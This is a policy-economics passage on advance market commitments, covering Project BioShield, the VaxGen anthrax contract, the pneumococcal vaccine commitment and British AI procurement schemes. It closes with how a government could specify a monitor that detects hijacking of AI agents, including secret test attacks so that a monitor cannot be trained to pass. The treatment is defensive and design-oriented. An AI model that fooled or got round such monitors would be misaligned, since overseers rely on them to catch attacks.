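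A buyer that suppliers distrust has to promise more to get the same result. In this example, a fully trusted buyer could get the work started by promising a margin of £37.5 million, but a buyer with a c of 60 per cent would have to promise £62.5 million.

The condition leaves out risk aversion and delay, which make real suppliers harder to persuade. A small firm that would go bankrupt if the project failed will want to do better than break even on average. A company that needs a 10 per cent annual return values £50 million due in ten years at only about £19 million today, so even a promise it fully trusted would be worth only about £4 million more than its £15 million cost.

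### Project BioShield

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the US government wanted drugs and vaccines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but drug companies saw almost no private market for them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) describes how Congress tried to create a market. Congress made an advance appropriation of $5.593 billion in its fiscal 2004 funding law for purchases over the ten years to 2013. In July 2004 it passed an act setting out how the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could spend the money.

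Officials had to complete several steps before a company had a promise it could rely on. The Department of Homeland Security first decided that a weapon was a "material threat" to the country. HHS then decided that a drug or vaccine was necessary and that no suitable one was available. The two departments sent a joint proposal to the White House, and HHS could sign a contract only after the proposal was approved. The contract fixed the quantity and price. HHS could sign it as much as eight years before it expected the product to get a licence, a limit Congress later raised to ten years.

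Kadlec (2013) points out in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* that the law promised a total sum but didn't specify which products the government would buy or how much of each. A company without a contract therefore knew the money existed but not whether any of it would pay for its product. Kadlec wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a policy research organisation, and argued for renewing the programme. He had worked on biodefence in the Bush White House, which proposed the programme.

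### The VaxGen contract

HHS signed the first BioShield contract in November 2004 with VaxGen, a small Californian company that had never licensed a vaccine. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for about $879 million, or nearly $12 a dose. It missed a development milestone, and HHS cancelled the contract in December 2006.

Kadlec summarises GAO's findings. HHS had signed the contract while the vaccine was at an early stage and VaxGen hadn't solved serious manufacturing problems. It called for the first 25 million doses within two years, which would have been unrealistic even for a larger manufacturer. VaxGen accepted that timetable although it lacked expertise and had few ways to raise more money. Nobody knew at the outset which tests the Food and Drug Administration would require before the vaccine could be used in an emergency, so VaxGen paid for expensive tests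 that didn't answer the regulator's questions.

In the investment condition, BioShield had raised c and M but not p, the chance of success. Even the largest drug companies get only about one in six candidates through human trials to a licence. A company that has to spend $300 million on a candidate with those odds needs a margin of $1.8 billion to break even, about twice the full price of the VaxGen contract. A guaranteed purchase on BioShield's scale could make it worthwhile for a company to finish a product that was nearly ready, but it was too small to cover the cost of developing most products from the beginning.

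The government lost two years but little money. It paid VaxGen $1.5 million, because it owed the full price only for vaccine that arrived. Over the fund's ten years, HHS bought 29 million doses of the existing licensed anthrax vaccine from Emergent BioSolutions for $700 million. That was about $24 a dose, twice VaxGen's price.

### Paying for progress

BioShield contracts can include milestone payments of up to half the contract's value before delivery. These payments help a supplier that doubts the buyer or can't wait for its money. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example moves £10 million of the £50 million to a milestone that the supplier has a 70 per cent chance of reaching, and sets that money aside when it signs. The milestone is worth £7 million to the supplier on average. The remaining £40 million, with c at 60 per cent and p at 40 per cent, is worth £9.6 million. The total is £16.6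 million, so the supplier now invests, although the buyer has promised no more than before.

In return, the buyer takes on some of the technical risk. There is a 30 per cent chance that the supplier reaches the milestone and then fails, leaving the buyer with no product after spending £10 million.

In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which runs the BioShield purchases and also pays companies to develop products that aren't ready for a BioShield contract. A company could now get public money for the most expensive stage of development, which lowers K, and a guaranteed order at the end.

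### Where the $5.6 billion went

Congress paid for much of BARDA's development work from the fund it had set aside for purchases.

| Use of the BioShield fund, 2004–2013 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contracts to buy drugs and vaccines | About $3.3 billion |
| Moved to BARDA, mainly for development | $1,825 million |
| Moved to basic research on biodefence and new infectious diseases | $304 million |
| Moved to preparations for pandemic flu | $137 million |
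| Cancelled outright | $25 million |

Congress cancelled or moved $2.291 billion, 41 per cent of the total. It did so in seven of the ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service, and took $415 million in each of the last three. Most of that money still went to the same field, and BARDA's payments dealt with the weakness VaxGen had exposed. But a company that had planned in 2005 to sell a finished drug to the government in 2012 found the fund much smaller than Congress had promised.

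c was not 59 per cent for every supplier. Signing a contract obligated the money, and Congress took money that HHS hadn't yet obligated. VaxGen lost its contract because it missed a milestone, not because the fund ran short. The risk of Congress taking the money fell mainly on companies still hoping for a contract, the companies the ten-year fund was supposed to reassure.

By June 2014 HHS had awarded contracts for 12 products to counter anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, radiation and nerve agents. President Bush had also named Ebola and plague when he proposed the programme, but HHS had bought nothing for either. Some purchases were very expensive per dose because the government was almost the only customer. For example, HHS committed $530 million for 125,000 doses of one anthrax treatment, or $4,240 each. Nobody can test how well the stockpile would work in a large attack, so the case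 for these prices depends on the break-even reasoning for rare disasters.

When the ten-year fund expired, BioShield went back to yearly funding. Congress had authorised $2.8 billion for the five years from 2014, an average of $560 million a year, but provided only $255 million in the first year, which HHS could keep until it was spent. In 2019 Congress authorised $7.1 billion for fiscal 2019 to 2028, and yearly funding later grew, reaching $825 million in fiscal 2024. That is more than the original fund's average of $559 million a year, though inflation accounts for most or all of the difference. Suppliers today can see a long record of purchases, but they have to guess how much Congress will appropriate each year.

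### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Unlike BioShield's contracts, which each named one supplier, an advance market commitment is open to any supplier whose product meets the specification. The largest so far was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries.

Five governments (Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia and Norway) and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion in a commitment that took effect in 2009. Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, ran it. The World Bank agreed to guarantee the donors' payments, so a supplier didn't have to worry that a donor might change its mind. That brought c closer to 1 than any single government's pledge would have.

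Suppliers could charge at most $3.50 a dose in the long run. For roughly the first fifth of the doses, the donors' fund added another $3.50 to help pay for the factory. A supplier's share of the fund depended on how much of the annual target of 200 million doses it agreed to supply. For example, a company that offered 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15 per cent of the target, could get 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. It would earn about $1.28 billion from 300 million doses, an average of $4.25 each. An independent committee judged whether each vaccine met the specification, but a supplier whose vaccine passed could still sell less than it hoped, because countries had to ask for the vaccine before anyone bought it.

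In 2010, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer signed the first agreements to supply pneumococcal vaccines under the advance market commitment. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, credit the programme's three vaccines with reaching 150 million children and saving an estimated 700,000 lives. That figure doesn't show what the commitment added, because the vaccines would have saved lives under almost any purchasing scheme. The economists therefore compared pneumococcal vaccine coverage with coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without such a commitment. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the rest of the world about five years sooner.

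This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because the two vaccines had different makers, production problems and levels of demand. Kremer had also helped develop the idea of advance market commitments.

Critics such as the health-policy scholar Donald Light and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors overpaid. Wyeth, which Pfizer bought in October 2009, had sold an earlier pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries since 2000. When the commitment took effect, GlaxoSmithKline's newer vaccine already had European approval and Wyeth's new version was close to getting it. The companies had already spent most of K and expected to recover it from rich customers. The critics therefore thought Gavi could have bargained for a lower price and used the savings to vaccinate more children.

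The defenders' best reply is that a company with a proven vaccine still has to build a factory large enough to supply poor countries, and it may hesitate if it fears that the buyer will force the price down once the factory exists. In that case p is close to 1, and K is the cost of the factory. The commitment probably encouraged the two companies to expand sooner, though nobody knows by how much or whether a smaller fund would have been enough.

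It did much less to bring in new developers. The Serum Institute of India got international approval for a third vaccine only at the end of 2019, ten years after the launch. The institute then charged about $2 a dose, well below the $3.50 ceiling. A commitment that had reserved more money for later entrants might have lowered the price sooner, but it would have given the first two companies less reason to build.

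### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

In November 2025 the British government extended guaranteed purchases to AI hardware, announcing £100 million to act as a "first customer" for new chips. Lumai, which designs such chips and could benefit, welcomed "a new set of Advance Market Commitments" in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025). The government modelled the promise on its purchases of Covid vaccines and would buy chips that met set performance standards, according to the news report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*.

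DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (June 2026) raised the sum to £150 million. The money is for inference chips, which run trained AI models, to go in a £750 million public supercomputer. DSIT planned to award the commitment that summer and then spend another £250 million on specialised hardware. DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, a notice seeking a site for the supercomputer, still described the commitment as "upcoming" and gave early 2028 as the expected start date for the first phase, which includes the new chips.

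The government has a use for these chips, which is one requirement of a good commitment. The supercomputer needs chips whoever makes them. But the plan's summary gives only a total, with no price per chip, quantity or performance standard. Until DSIT signs a contract that sets these, a chip company has only a statement of intent, which it can't enforce. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes the £150 million as "an advance commitment to buy novel chips from innovative startups and British firms", but Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* notes that DSIT doesn't guarantee that the chips will be British. A foreign company might win the order, so a British start-up has to lower its estimate of c.

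The chips themselves aren't safety products. DSIT does want more secure hardware, and its plan separately includes £18 million for research on hardware security.

### The British scheme that covers AI agents

Another British scheme includes work on AI safety. It is separate from the chip commitment, although both began with £100 million. Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies, opened its R&D Procurement Scheme on 31 August 2026. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* lists four initial challenges, including one on testing the security and resilience of AI agents, which is run with the National Cyber Security Centre.

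Sovereign AI's *Procurement* describes two options for what suppliers in the agent challenge should produce. The first is a method, ideally automatic, that an organisation's head of information security can use to judge the risk of a particular agent in a particular setting. The second is a way to lower that risk through the system's design, monitoring and controls. In the benefits chatbot example, the first would help the office decide whether to let an agent issue payments, and the second might be the program that blocks large payments until an official approves them.

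The scheme pays for development but doesn't promise to buy the finished product. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and Sovereign AI expects most to be between £1 million and £3 million (*Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*, 2026). They cover research, trials and testing "before wider deployment". Suppliers keep their intellectual property, and a small firm with cash-flow problems may get some of the money upfront.

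A contract of this kind lowers K. Suppose a monitor costs £3 million to develop and the government pays £2 million of it. The supplier then needs an expected margin of only £1 million from later sales. A £10 million margin would provide that if the monitor had a 50 per cent chance of technical success and a 20 per cent chance of finding customers. That can be enough to start work on a small tool. But a company won't spend £15 million of its own on these terms, because no department has committed to buy the product.

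Sovereign AI prefers products that many organisations can adopt, such as ones built on open-source software. This suits a government that wants safer agents across the economy, but such products may also be easier to copy. A supplier that expects copies will expect a smaller M and want the government to cover more of the cost.

In August Sovereign AI was offering "up to" £100 million through the scheme, and by December the published total had grown to £180 million. Both figures are limits on what the scheme may spend, not sums that any supplier can claim.

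On 2 December 2026 the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first two contracts, worth £3.1 million and £2 million, together less than 3 per cent of the £180 million. Arondite will help the armed forces switch between AI models, and Doubleword will try to halve the cost of running them. Neither contract is for the agent challenge. A further round opens on 7 December, so agent-security companies may still win contracts, but so far they have only been invited to compete.

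### What an AI safety commitment would have to specify

A government that wanted a large new safety product could combine the two British approaches by paying for some of the development and promising to buy the result. If it wanted a monitor that detects attempts to hijack AI agents, for example, it would have to write down what counts as success before anyone had built the monitor.

A guaranteed purchase needs a test that suppliers can't pass by luck or preparation. The contract might require a monitor to catch 90 per cent of attacks. It would also need to limit false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything catches every attack. The buyer should keep the attacks secret and write some of them after the supplier has delivered, so that the supplier can't train the monitor on them.

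A test with more attacks is also less likely to pass a weak monitor or fail a good one. A monitor that really catches 85 per cent of attacks has about a 10 per cent chance of catching at least 90 out of 100. If the supplier may try five times with fresh attacks, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40 per cent. With 400 attacks per test and the same 90 per cent pass mark, the chance is well under 1 per cent for one try and less than 2 per cent for five. A monitor that really catches 93 per cent would fail the short test about one time in eleven, but the long one less than one time in a hundred. With the longer test, a supplier with a good product can therefore count on a higher p and needs a smaller promise.

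A buyer that runs the test itself can also cheat by failing a sound product to avoid paying. Gavi's donors dealt with this by leaving the decision to an independent committee, and buyers making an AI commitment could do the same.

A guaranteed purchase depends on the buyer still needing the product when it is ready. Anthrax hardly changes in ten years, so a vaccine against it stays useful. If an AI monitor took 18 months to develop, the leading AI model would change about 11 times in that period, at the median pace Epoch AI found. The specification should therefore describe what the monitor has to do for any agent that connects to it in a standard way, rather than how it should work with one model. Several agencies could also commit together, so that the order still stands if one of them stops using its agents.

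A government can make its promise more believable by agreeing to pay if it breaks it. If the supplier meets the specification and the government refuses to buy, the supplier could receive a fixed sum B. The investment condition becomes

p × [c·M + (1 − c)·B] ≥ K

In the original example, with c at 60 per cent, a B of £18.75 million is just enough to make the supplier invest. This works only if the supplier trusts the government to pay B, so the government should set that money aside when it signs the contract. BioShield's history suggests that money under contract is much safer than money still in a fund.

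**Terms for changing the specification.** Attackers will invent methods that nobody foresaw when the government wrote the test. If the government can't update the test, it may have to buy a monitor that stops only old attacks, but if it can change the test whenever it likes, suppliers won't know which evidence they will need, as happened to VaxGen.

A workable compromise is to allow changes to the test on fixed dates and pay the supplier for large ones. In the example with a fully trusted buyer, the supplier expects to receive £20 million and spend £15 million, for a profit of £5 million. If each change adds £3 million to its costs, the supplier would still expect a profit after one change but a loss after two, so it would want the contract to cover the second. The contract could also let a supplier that has passed the old test sell a limited number of monitors while it works towards passing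 the new one.

The price has to allow for uncertainty about K. If a government assumes K is £15 million and the work costs only £5 million, it will overpay, as critics say Gavi did. It could reduce that risk by copying Gavi's two-part price, paying, for example, £1 million each for the first 20 installations and £100,000 each for later ones, since another copy of the software costs little to make. It could also reserve part of the order for a second supplier, though each supplier would then expect a smaller M.

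These terms help only when someone can specify the product. A government can promise to pay for a monitor that achieves a defined detection rate, or for a system that enforces a defined limit on which files an agent may open. It can't yet write a test of whether an AI model behaves well in every situation, so a commitment to buy such a model would either never pay out or pay for a model that doesn't meet that standard.
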